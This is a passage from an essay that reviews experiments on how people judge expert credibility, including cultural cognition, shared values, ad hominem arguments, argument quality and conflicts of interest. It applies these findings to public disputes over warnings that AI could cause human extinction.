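Cultural cognition is the tendency to form beliefs about risk that suit the values of one's own group. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested whether it also affects whom people regard as an expert. They surveyed about 1,500 American adults on their attitudes to social rank and to collective control over individuals. Hierarchical individualists accept differences of rank and dislike interference with business, while egalitarian communitarians dislike inequality and want society to look after its members.

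Participants imagined that a friend was deciding whether to rely on a book. They saw the author's photograph, an impressive academic CV and an excerpt. One author wrote about climate change, another about burying nuclear waste and another about laws that let people carry concealed guns. Each author's CV stayed the same, but participants read a randomly assigned excerpt in which the author called the risk either high or low.

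When the climate author called the risk high, 88 percent of egalitarian communitarians agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23 percent of hierarchical individualists did. When he called it low, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him as an expert. The same thing happened with guns and, less strongly, with nuclear waste.

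This is a problem for anyone who wants the public to follow the scientific consensus. If people stop regarding a scientist as an expert when the scientist disagrees with them, each side can count the experts honestly and find that most share its view. In the 27-country experiment, climate messages worked better on the political right, which suggests that this tendency has limits.

The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, doubts that many ordinary people define themselves by an ideology. Ordinary people have friends, neighbours and colleagues who share their values, and their politics are a rough guide to who those friends, neighbours and colleagues are. Kahan has argued that a person's opinion on climate change has almost no effect on the climate but can greatly affect their friendships. Karpf said something similar about the rationalists who warn about AI.

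### Trust first, competence afterwards

In a related theory called salient value similarity, Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich proposed that people trust those who seem to share the values that matter in a particular situation. A parent who lives near a chemical plant might care whether its manager puts children's health above profit, but not what the manager thinks about taxes.

For *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (2000), Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth surveyed students in Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The students' answers fitted a model in which shared values lead to trust, and trust makes a technology seem less risky and more beneficial. But a survey can't show which of these came first. In a later review, *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), Siegrist acknowledged that most of the research has this limitation, and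 concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people asked.

The usual questionnaire makes the problem worse because it includes the item "supports my views" alongside items about whether the other party shares one's values and goals. Someone who likes nuclear power will naturally say that the people running the power stations support their views, so part of the correlation may only show that people trust those who agree with them.

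*Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) reports an experiment that avoided this by assigning the advisers' values at random. In it, 152 students in London estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, mining and taking heroin. Each student had two advisers, one whose errors were typically four times as large as the other's. Before starting, the students agreed or disagreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things", and saw that one adviser had given the same answers as they had, while the other had given the opposite answer every time.

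Students trusted an adviser more if the adviser had been accurate and if the adviser shared their values. The two effects seemed separate, so shared values did not make students ignore accuracy. But accuracy had a surprisingly small effect. On a scale where 0.5 means relying equally on both advisers and 1 means relying only on the better one, students averaged about 0.6.

In a stronger version of the theory, people decide whom they like and then conclude that those people are competent. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, tested this with a task unrelated to politics. Participants tried to learn by trial and error which coloured shapes were "blaps", but they could only guess, because nothing about a shape made it a blap. Between shapes they answered political questions, and after each answer they saw the response of one of four computer programs presented as other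 people. Two of the programs agreed with the participant's politics 80 percent of the time and two only 20 percent, and one of each pair was good at identifying blaps. Later, participants chose whose answers to see when judging new shapes, believing that they could earn more by doing well.

| Source | Correct about shapes | Competence rating (out of 100) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 80% | 75 | 33% |
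| Like-minded, guessing | 50% | 69 | 30% |
| Opposed, accurate | 80% | 63 | 24% |
| Opposed, guessing | 50% | 56 | 13% |

Participants thought that a politically like-minded source who was guessing was better at the task than a political opponent who was usually right, and they consulted the guesser more often. They did so despite fairly good evidence that the opponent was better. Each participant saw every source judge 20 shapes, and someone who is right 80 percent of the time is about 47 times more likely to get 16 of 20 right than someone who is guessing. However, 57 of the original 154 participants never got to choose whom to consult, because they failed a test of which sources were similar to them. The remaining participants had paid attention to the sources' political answers, so the experiment may overstate how much politics affects people who pay less attention to it.

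It is sensible to look for shared values in some advisers, though not to consult political allies about coloured shapes. Calling a technology safe enough is partly a judgement about how much risk is worth taking, and an expert who shares the listener's values will probably make a similar judgement. Hubinger's 10 percent figure should not include that kind of judgement. A listener who shares none of his values therefore has reason to be wary of his advice about what to do, but much less reason to doubt the figure.

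People can also trust an expert's values and still think the technology is dangerous. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, a study of genetically modified food in China, describes the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg's objection that social trust explains little of how people see risks. Residents near a proposed nuclear waste site could trust the industry's experts and still reject the site because they doubted that anyone yet knew enough about the possible harm. Someone could likewise think Amodei is honest and well-meaning but still doubt that anyone knows how to control superintelligence.

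### How a warning changes a scientist's perceived politics

Listeners often don't know an expert's politics, so they guess them from the subject the expert discusses. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018) showed 808 Americans part of a newspaper article by an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. Each participant read about the dangers of marijuana, climate change, flu or severe weather, and Wilson never recommended a policy.

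Participants who read about marijuana rated Wilson almost half a point more conservative on a five-point scale than those who read about flu or severe weather. Those who read about climate change rated him about a quarter of a point more liberal. On average, people still placed him near the middle.

Wilson also lost credibility by discussing a controversial subject. His rating on an eight-point scale was 0.56 points lower when he discussed marijuana than when he discussed flu, and 0.33 points lower when he discussed climate change. His perceived politics did not explain these losses in the sample as a whole, perhaps because liberals and conservatives reacted to his politics differently. In an analysis by group, seeming more conservative when he discussed marijuana raised his credibility by about 0.2 points among conservatives and lowered it by 0.4 among liberals. Seeming liberal when he discussed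 climate change lowered his credibility by about 0.2 points among conservatives but did not raise it among liberals.

The figures for the two groups are weaker evidence than the overall losses because people were randomly assigned an article to read but formed their own views of Wilson's politics. Some may have assumed he belonged to the other side because they already disliked him.

*Public perception of scientists* (Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum, 2023) reports an experiment on how knowing a scientist's political party affects people's choice of advisers. In March 2020, 1,005 American adults chose between imaginary scientists, presented in pairs, for a board advising their local government. The scientists differed in sex, race, field and employer, and half the participants also saw whether each was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent.

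Republicans favoured Republican scientists, while Democrats liked Democrats and independents about equally. Participants who saw the scientists' parties also gave less weight to the scientists' fields and employers. But party mattered less when participants rated how qualified the scientists were. This counts against the strong version of the theory, because people could apparently recognise that a scientist from the other party knew the subject and still prefer someone else for the job. Politics affected judgements of competence more in the blap experiment, perhaps because its participants had no CVs to consult.

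Republicans also preferred scientists who worked in industry, while Democrats preferred those at universities. If the same is true of AI experts, Hubinger's job at Anthropic might make him more credible to Republicans, and Bengio's academic career might make him more credible to Democrats. This is only a guess, since people may see an AI company differently from industry in general.

### Bias or different starting points

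The main objection to cultural cognition is that unbiased people could behave in much the same way. If a stranger says that the earth is flat, a listener can reasonably conclude that the stranger knows little about astronomy. Someone confident that climate change is harmless could reason the same way about an author who says it is dangerous.

Suppose a competent author is right about such questions 90 percent of the time and an incompetent one is right half the time, and that a reader initially thinks either kind is equally likely. If *p* is how likely the reader thinks the danger is, then after reading a warning the reader should think

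probability that the author is competent = (0.1 + 0.8*p*) / (0.6 + 0.8*p*).

Two unbiased readers who have read the same CV and the same warning should still disagree about whether the author is competent. A reader who was 90 percent sure of the danger beforehand should now put the chance that the author is competent at 62 percent, while one who thought the danger only 10 percent likely should put it at 26 percent.

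Good credentials should narrow the gap. If both readers had started out 90 percent sure that the author was competent, they would end at 94 and 76 percent. Kahan and colleagues found a very large gap even though they gave their authors excellent credentials. Their measure could explain this. They counted how many people agreed that the author was an expert, and a modest difference in confidence can lead one person to agree and another to disagree.

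In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand identified the general problem with a common type of experiment, which Kahan's resembles. In these experiments, researchers describe the same methods to everyone but change whether the conclusion suits the reader's politics. People usually already believe a conclusion that suits their politics, so the experiment can't show whether they accept it because they want it to be true or because it seems likely.

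To tell the two apart, researchers need a message that people would like to be true but consider no more likely than its opposite. Thaler (2020) created such messages in *The Fake News Effect*. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime, refugees and climate change, each time giving a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their number, and had to judge whether the message came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied.

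Participants considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be true, so neither message was evidence of its source's honesty, and an unbiased person would trust both equally. Thaler's participants thought that messages favouring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the honest source. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political subjects, was larger among stronger partisans and was replicated in a new sample a year later. Participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected them.

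So wanting something to be true affects whom people trust, and prior beliefs can't explain all of it. At nine points, the effect is moderate and much smaller than the 65-point gap over the climate author. The two numbers measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but honest differences in belief probably account for a good part of what Kahan found.

The two explanations also predict different effects of a warning on the listener. In the example where both readers began by giving the author an even chance of being competent, the sceptical reader should come to respect the author less but worry somewhat more, raising their estimate of the danger from 10 to 21 percent. A reader who dismisses the author without becoming more worried is either biased or thinks that such authors would warn whether or not the danger was real. Critics of the AI companies do think that, so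 their failure to become more worried is not in itself a sign of bias.

### Whether AI risk is becoming partisan

Americans have known for years which party tends to worry more about climate change, but worry about AI has not split as clearly by party. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and a study from the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opinions about AI scientists were less divided by party than opinions about climate scientists. That October, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

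The values that Kahan measured don't clearly predict people's views on AI either. Individualists might dislike both regulating AI and the power it could give to governments and a few companies. Egalitarians might welcome a reason to restrain those companies but resent hearing it from the executives who run them.

The second reaction was visible in September 2026, when Seymour, writing in Jacobin, distrusted the people giving the warnings as much as Sacks did on the right. This fits salient value similarity better than a simple division between left and right, in which people on the left would accept any warning that made an industry look dangerous and Jacobin would have welcomed Coxon's. The alarm that Sanders and Cruz shared doesn't fit such a division either.

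AI also showed signs of becoming a more partisan issue. Sacks had attacked Anthropic while working for a Republican White House, and other critics had linked Amodei to a movement and Coxon to a party. But in the midterm elections, the political committees on each side of the dispute over AI regulation supported candidates from both parties, so their spending did not clearly link either position to one party.

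This evidence is better for judging politicians and commentators than voters. Voters may follow their leaders, as they did on climate change, where Republicans and Democrats grew further apart over many years as their leaders took opposing positions. Opinion on AI may be especially prone to this kind of division because AI is hard to understand. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026), a study of how people judge news on politicised subjects, found more motivated reasoning on complex topics than on simple ones, and less among people with more trust in institutions.

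Polls that measure only how worried people are could miss the early stages of such a change, because Republicans and Democrats might stay equally worried while coming to trust different experts. An experiment like Vraga and colleagues' might detect it sooner. If readers assumed Dr Wilson was a Democrat just because he wrote that AI was dangerous, they would already be treating the warning as one party's opinion.

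## The view that the argument should be judged and the speaker ignored

The digital rights group Fight for the Future believed the warning even though it distrusted the AI companies. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), published six days after Coxon resigned, the group's director, Evan Greer, said that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should take the technology's danger seriously. Greer wanted Congress to regulate AI strictly without entrenching the largest companies, and to listen to independent experts and affected communities instead of executives.

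Someone who trusts nothing the executives say can't learn from them that AI is dangerous. Greer can still consistently distrust them and think AI is dangerous, because there can be other grounds for thinking so, and the group had already campaigned against the use of AI in surveillance and warfare. On the fifth view, reasons are good or bad whoever gives them, so listeners should examine the reasons and ignore the speaker. Greer doesn't go quite that far, since lawmakers who seek out independent experts are still choosing whom to trust.

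### When it is fair to attack the speaker

An ad hominem argument is an attempt to discredit a claim by criticizing the person who makes it. Textbooks usually call this a fallacy, because a speaker's character or motives can't make a claim false. For example, a company that sells smoke alarms can be right that a building is on fire, even though it profits when people worry about fires.

The philosopher Douglas Walton was more lenient. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), he distinguished between lowering a speaker's credibility, which can be fair, and rejecting the speaker's claim outright. A lawyer may reasonably attack a witness's honesty, because the jury is relying on the witness's word. Walton suggested asking whether there is evidence for the attack, whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the critic concludes only that the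 speaker deserves less trust or that the claim is false. By these tests, calling a warning a sales pitch can be fair if the critic means only that Amodei's forecasts deserve less trust, but the third test rules it out if the critic means that there is no danger.

Some philosophers use the term "circumstantial ad hominem" for attacks on a speaker's conflict of interest, but Walton used it for attacks on a speaker whose actions don't match their words. In one of his examples, a parent who smokes tells a child not to, and the child replies, "You smoke yourself." The child can fairly doubt the parent's sincerity but would be wrong to conclude that smoking is harmless. The parent might also explain that nicotine is addictive.

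People often say that if AI companies really thought AI could kill everyone, they would stop building it. A child might say the same to a parent who smokes but warns against smoking. Addiction can explain why the parent keeps smoking despite believing the warning, and the companies similarly say they keep building AI because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. Even if this is only an excuse, the companies' behaviour is poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous, just as the parent's habit is poor evidence about whether smoking harms the lungs.

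Aikin (2025) says in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments* that a conflict of interest is a reason to look for corroboration before believing someone. This rule applies equally to Amodei and the head of Nvidia. But Aikin doubts that people apply such rules evenly. They tend to see attacks by their own side as fair questions and attacks by the other side as fallacies, much as sports fans see more fouls by the opposing team. He also cites an experiment in which people read a balanced article about nanotechnology, some with hostile comments underneath. The comments made existing opinions more extreme. Aikin concludes that it is usually better not to attack the speaker when there is other evidence to discuss.

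### How an argument can replace authority

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Amodei met at the 2013 conversation about MIRI, has used probability theory to explain why a speaker's standing can stop mattering. If a technology is dangerous, there will probably be good arguments that it is, and experts who study those arguments will tend to believe them. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that a good argument exists. Someone who has seen the argument and understood it no longer needs the sign:

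probability of danger, given the argument and the expert's belief = probability of danger, given the argument.

In such cases, statisticians say that the argument "screens off" the expert's belief. The reverse isn't true, because someone who knows only what the expert believes can still learn a lot from the argument.

Suppose the chance that a good argument for danger exists is 80 percent if a technology is dangerous and 10 percent if it is safe. An expert warns 90 percent of the time if there is a good argument and 10 percent of the time if there isn't. The warning alone should raise a listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 5 percent to about 18 percent. If the expert profits from alarm and would warn 60 percent of the time even without a good argument, the estimate should rise only to about 7 percent. But a listener who has checked the argument and found it good should be at about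 30 percent in both cases, since the expert's motives no longer matter.

The speaker's expertise still matters a little in practice, as Yudkowsky accepts. A good expert is more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and some steps in an argument depend on judgement that takes years to acquire. The forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* objects that Yudkowsky's own early arguments for a very sudden leap to powerful AI left many counterarguments unanswered. When people later published some of those counterarguments, a number of readers became more sympathetic to the idea of slower progress. A reader who checked every step of the original arguments in 2005 would have missed these counterarguments because nobody had written them up yet.

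A speaker with something to gain may also leave out evidence on purpose. In one of Aikin's examples, young adults carrying book bags on a college campus are probably students, but not if they are also wearing visitor badges. Someone who wants them to seem like students could mention only the bags. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Amodei's essay left out test results that would make a takeover of the internet seem less likely. An executive who argues that AI is safe could leave out alarming results just as easily.

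### Nonsense from a physicist

Many people give weight to the speaker even when there is no argument. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two meaningless statements that they had generated with a program that strings together New Age buzzwords. They randomly assigned one statement to an invented particle physicist, pictured with a chalkboard, and the other to an invented spiritual authority, pictured with stars.

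On a seven-point scale, participants rated the physicist's nonsense 0.70 points more credible than the guru's. The physicist's statement scored higher in every country, though the gap was smaller among religious people. About 76 percent of participants rated it at or above the midpoint, compared with 55 percent for the guru's.

This looks like credibility bias, because no qualification can make a meaningless sentence true, but participants didn't know that the statements were meaningless. The median answer was the middle of the scale, which may have meant "I can't tell". Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that respected scientists have often been right about things that sound absurd, such as preventing a disease by injecting a virus. The main comparison was between two authorities, so it can't show whether people gave the physicist too much credit or the guru too little.

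Syllogisms are a cleaner test, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on who states them. *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations* mentions an experiment in which people accepted conclusions more readily from a Harvard psychologist than from a mechanic, but cautions that the result needs replication.

People may also rely on experts without noticing. In an experiment described in *You Understand, So I Understand*, participants who read that experts understood a new scientific finding thought they understood it better themselves and were more inclined to believe it. This is a problem for the fifth view, because someone who reads that Hinton finds an argument for danger compelling, or that LeCun finds it silly, may feel they have reached that conclusion by judging the argument themselves.

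### Prize-winners outside their field

The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested the idea and found that it didn't work, Pauling accused them of fraud and carelessness. Companies that sold vitamin C paid for his campaign to promote it. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling as an example of experts who judge questions in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills to do it well. People were misled if they relied on Pauling's prizes instead of the trials.

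Experts often trespass on other fields without realising it, because many questions belong to several fields. Ballantyne gives the example of what caused the extinction of the dinosaurs, which involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will cause human extinction involves at least computer science, security and the behaviour of companies and governments under pressure. Hinton and Bengio share their Turing Award, which is for computer science alone, with LeCun, who dismisses the danger. Anyone who cites Hinton's prizes in support of the warning should give LeCun's award similar weight against it.

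Ballantyne considers several defences that a trespasser might offer, including that skills from one field carry over to another. Sometimes they do. In a 1941 experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adapted faster when the researchers moved it to a new depth. But the new task was very similar to the old one. Hinton's and LeCun's skills might carry over fairly well to judging whether engineers can control a neural network, and less well to judging whether governments would act in time.

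Ballantyne advises trespassers to learn the other field or be less confident. Nobody has mastered every field that bears on extinction from AI, so for now the advice means that both sides should be less confident, but it doesn't mean that the danger is small. Experts can also make conditional claims. Hinton could say that if companies build AI smarter than people, they may be unable to control it, and let others judge whether companies will build it. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, cites a simpler guideline from the philosopher Mikkel Gerken: experts speaking outside their field should make this clear when listeners might otherwise take them for experts in it.

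### When people weigh the argument

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo described two routes to persuasion in their elaboration likelihood model. On the central route, people think carefully about the arguments, while on the peripheral route they rely on cues such as the speaker's title. In the model, people take the central route when they are both motivated and able to think about the message.

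In the classic test, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), undergraduates listened to a proposal that all students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some heard that the exam might start the next year, and others that it might start in ten years, after they had left. The arguments were either strong or weak, and came either from a national commission on higher education or from a class at a local high school. Students whom the exam could affect were swayed more by the quality of the arguments than by their source, while the others were swayed more by the source.

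Chaiken (1980) also found that people who cared about an issue were more persuaded by six arguments than by fewer, whether or not they liked the speaker. People who didn't care were swayed by a likeable speaker but not by extra arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, likewise found that sports celebrities in magazine advertisements had more influence on people who were less involved with the product.

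Extinction would affect everyone, so people have a reason to think hard about the arguments over AI. A warning about the next 6 to 12 months, like Amodei's, might encourage this more than one about the distant future. But people also need some knowledge of the subject, and few know as much about controlling AI as students know about exams. Someone who cares but can't follow the arguments may still rely on their opinion of the speaker.

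Caring about the outcome doesn't always make people judge arguments fairly. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* calls the evidence on this "somewhat unstable" and proposes that a personal stake leads to unbiased thinking only in people who know little about the subject. People with developed opinions might use their knowledge to defend those opinions. In these experiments, a "strong" argument is one that people find convincing when they think about it, and it may not be sound.

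### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how likely 89 people thought AI was, both before and after the event, to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

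| Had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The "experts" were people who described their own knowledge of the arguments as expert, and they weren't necessarily AI researchers. Their views may have stayed the same because they had already heard the arguments, which is what we would expect if people respond to arguments, or because they saw flaws that newcomers missed. Ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if each had been as likely to move up as people who had heard a great deal, there would have been about an 8 percent chance that none did.

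The audience chose to come, so its starting estimates are useless as a guide to public opinion. People who spend an evening at a talk about extinction are likely to be worried already. The results may also exaggerate the talk's effect, because people who find the idea ridiculous probably stayed at home, and they might have been harder to persuade. If only a third of the public responded as this audience did, and the rest did not change their estimates, the same talk would raise the public's average by about 2 points instead of 6. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed.

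The event had no comparison group that heard weaker arguments or a less prominent speaker, so it can't show whether Soares's reasons or his standing persuaded people. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with him. Soares had a conflict of interest because he helped write up a study of his own persuasiveness, but he and Kestin reported the unfavourable result among experts and most of these limitations.

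### When convincing arguments are no guide

The newcomers may have been right to change their views, or they may just not have known the best replies. Alexander, who defends the AI warnings, has also explained why many people should distrust arguments that convince them. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on Slate Star Codex, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and claimed that Venus had been a comet. Alexander found the book obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This ended only when he read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

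If false arguments convince someone as often as true ones do, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change their estimate of how likely the conclusion is. If true arguments convince them twice as often, being convinced should raise a 5 percent estimate to about 9.5 percent. A warning from the neutral expert in the earlier table, with a ratio of nine, should raise it to 32 percent. A layperson who relied on their own reaction to the argument instead of on that expert would be using the weaker evidence. So whether to judge the argument or the speaker depends partly on which the listener is better at judging.

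This is a serious problem for the fifth view, because people who argue about AI in public have had years of practice. Someone might be convinced after an hour with Soares, then convinced of the opposite after an hour with LeCun. Hearing both at least shows the listener how easily they can be persuaded.

But Alexander's solution is harder to apply to AI than to ancient history, because archaeologists agree that Velikovsky was wrong, while AI experts disagree about extinction. A person who distrusts all arguments and finds no consensus will keep whatever opinion they started with, usually that extinction from AI sounds too strange to be true. Strangeness is some evidence against a claim, but Alexander admits that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would notice when a basic and widely accepted belief was wrong.

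Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but he thinks most people should almost never follow an argument to a strange conclusion. That advice seems too broad for the AI dispute, because some of its arguments are easy to judge. Most adults can assess Karpf's objection about evaluators' pay, or Sacks's about a fixed computing threshold, without knowing who made it. A layperson would find it much harder to judge whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, so it still makes sense to ask who is making that argument and what they might have left out.

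## Experiments on how conflicts of interest change belief

People who learn that a speaker has money at stake may think less of the speaker, doubt the claim, or both. For example, a reader of Sacks's attack on Anthropic might decide that Amodei is a schemer and still fear AI as much as before. Most experiments on financial interests concern medicine or food, and their results differ on how often distrust of the speaker leads to doubt about the claim.

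### Attacks on motives and attacks on competence

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) tested which criticisms of a scientist make people doubt the scientist's findings. They gave 439 students at American colleges a list of scientific claims on invented or unfamiliar subjects, so that nobody would already have firm opinions. In one, a Dr Martinez said that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims appeared alone and others with a sentence of criticism. Students rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), and were told to judge the claim's truth, not the researcher. The team then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83.

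The table shows how many points of support a claim lost, on average, after each kind of criticism.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
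| The researcher's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers consider the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The conflict of interest lowered belief in the claim by 0.41 standard deviations among students and 0.58 among adults, both moderate effects. There were no statistically significant differences between the effects of the first four criticisms, and the last two had no statistically significant effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the research to lower belief more than criticism of the researcher's motives.

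The consulting contract lowered ratings as much as a missing control group did. This is odd, because a study without a control group can't show that the powder does anything, whereas a paid consultant may have run a good study. But people overreacted to the contract less than this comparison suggests. One of the claims had an average rating of 3.03 when it appeared alone, so a drop of about 0.6 would leave the average reader near the middle of the scale, which is roughly where someone who knows nothing about the subject and has decided to ignore the speaker should be.

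Sloppiness hardly mattered, which is also odd because a sloppy researcher is more likely to be wrong. The wording may partly explain this, because it presented the fabricated data as the finding of an official investigation and the sloppiness as only an opinion among colleagues. If the result carries over to AI, people who attack Coxon's credentials, as Bode did, will change fewer minds than people who call the warnings a sales pitch.

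### When the dissenter has the stake

In public disputes, people often hear one expert contradict another, and the dissenter may have a conflict of interest. Van Antwerpen and colleagues studied this situation in three small experiments. Participants read 16 news items of about 50 words each, based on real headlines from the journals Nature and Science. In each item, one scientist reported a finding and another called it debatable. In one, the dissenter was a biomedical scientist who worked either at a university or for a producer of weight-loss pills. The experimenters also varied whether the dissenter was an expert in the relevant field.

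People who take motives into account should believe a finding more when the person disputing it has a stake. The 105 Australian psychology students in the first experiment did so, but only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average belief was 6.06 when the dissenter had a stake and 5.67 otherwise, a difference of 0.21 standard deviations. Only students who knew more science showed this effect. In the other two samples (110 people recruited online from 22 countries and 105 Australian adults), the dissenter's stake had no significant effect on belief in the finding or on trust in the scientist who reported it.

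The Australian adults also rated how trustworthy the dissenters were, giving those with a stake 3.96 out of 10 and those without one 4.95, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. But they did not believe the disputed finding any more when the dissenter had a stake.

Many participants may not have noticed the dissenter's conflict of interest. When the experimenters asked, for each item, whether the dissenter had one, participants answered correctly about 12 times out of 16. Guessing would give 8 correct answers, so they probably recognised whether there was a conflict in only about half the items. By the same calculation, they recognised whether the dissenter had the right expertise in nearly three-quarters. The dissenter's expertise affected belief in all three samples, by 0.14 to 0.32 standard deviations.

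Barnes and colleagues found that motives mattered and competence didn't, while van Antwerpen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The studies described people differently, which probably explains much of the difference. In van Antwerpen and colleagues' study, the dissenters without relevant expertise were specialists in another field, which is different from being bad at one's own. The study also only mentioned the dissenter's employer, while Barnes and colleagues used a whole sentence to say that a company was paying the researcher. A stake may therefore affect belief mainly when someone draws attention to it, as Sacks did with Anthropic's.

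### Research with a company as a partner

In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017), Besley, McCright and colleagues asked people to judge research that had not yet produced results. In the first study, 526 American adults read about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fat in food are harmful. The partners were some combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit. Participants rated how fairly the partners would conduct the research, for instance whether they would hide unwelcome findings. They also said whether they would use the results to decide what to eat, share them, or want the government to pay attention to them. A second study asked 627 people about research into possible health benefits of genetically modified grains.

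Including Kellogg's in a partnership lowered perceived fairness by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale in the first study and by 0.73 in the second. It also made people less willing to use the results, by 0.61 and 0.44 points. Lower perceived fairness statistically accounted for these drops, since including Kellogg's made little difference among people who thought the partnerships equally fair. The link between perceived fairness and willingness is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the partners but not people's opinions of them.

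Respectable partners raised Kellogg's fairness score a little. In the first study, Kellogg's scored 3.64 on its own and 4.18 with the Union of Concerned Scientists. The nonprofit scored 5.42 on its own, so it lost more from the partnership than Kellogg's gained. With all three partners, Kellogg's scored 4.56. These averages are rough because each comes from only 26 to 39 people.

When METR or any other group puts evaluators inside an AI company, the public might likewise come to trust the evaluators less without trusting the company much more. However, an evaluator who inspects a company is more independent than a research partner, and Besley and colleagues did not describe any safeguards that might have reassured people.

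In a third study, 222 people wrote comments on the trans fat proposal. Of those shown a partnership that included Kellogg's, 77 percent wrote something negative, compared with 28 percent of the others. One person wrote that a food company's involvement "makes me think of the tobacco industry and all that corruption".

### Doctors reading about drug trials

Doctors often read about trials funded by drug companies, so they should be better than most people at allowing for a company's interests. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published an experiment with 269 American internists (specialists in adult medicine). According to the New England Journal of Medicine's summary, each doctor read three abstracts of trials of imaginary drugs. The researchers varied the quality of the methods and the funding disclosure, which named either no funder, the US National Institutes of Health, or a drug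 company with financial ties to the lead author.

The doctors could tell good methods from bad. But even when the methods were equally good, they had less confidence in company-funded trials and were less willing to prescribe the drugs. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (Lacasse and Leo, 2011) reports a smaller experiment in which hospital clinicians read a description of an invented antidepressant study. Those who read that the lead researcher had several conflicts of interest rated the study 31 percent less credible. Their odds of recommending the drug were about a sixth of the other group's, but this estimate was uncertain enough that the true reduction could be small.

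Two other experiments found almost no effect. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented antipsychotic, and 395 completed the survey. Those who read that a drug company had funded the trial rated its credibility 4.64 out of 10 on average, and the others rated it 4.76. The difference could easily have been chance. Yet when the researchers asked directly, the same psychiatrists agreed strongly that a drug company can influence a study's results, averaging 8.0 out of 10.

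In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) used 75 real abstracts, all from company-funded trials that had favoured the drug. They randomly assigned 354 French general practitioners to read an abstract that did not mention money, one that named the funder, or one that named the funder and disclosed the researchers' own financial ties. Doctors who saw both the funder and the ties were 0.4 points less confident on a ten-point scale than those who saw neither, but the true effect could have been anything from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.4. Although the experiment was large enough to find a big effect, it could have missed a modest one.

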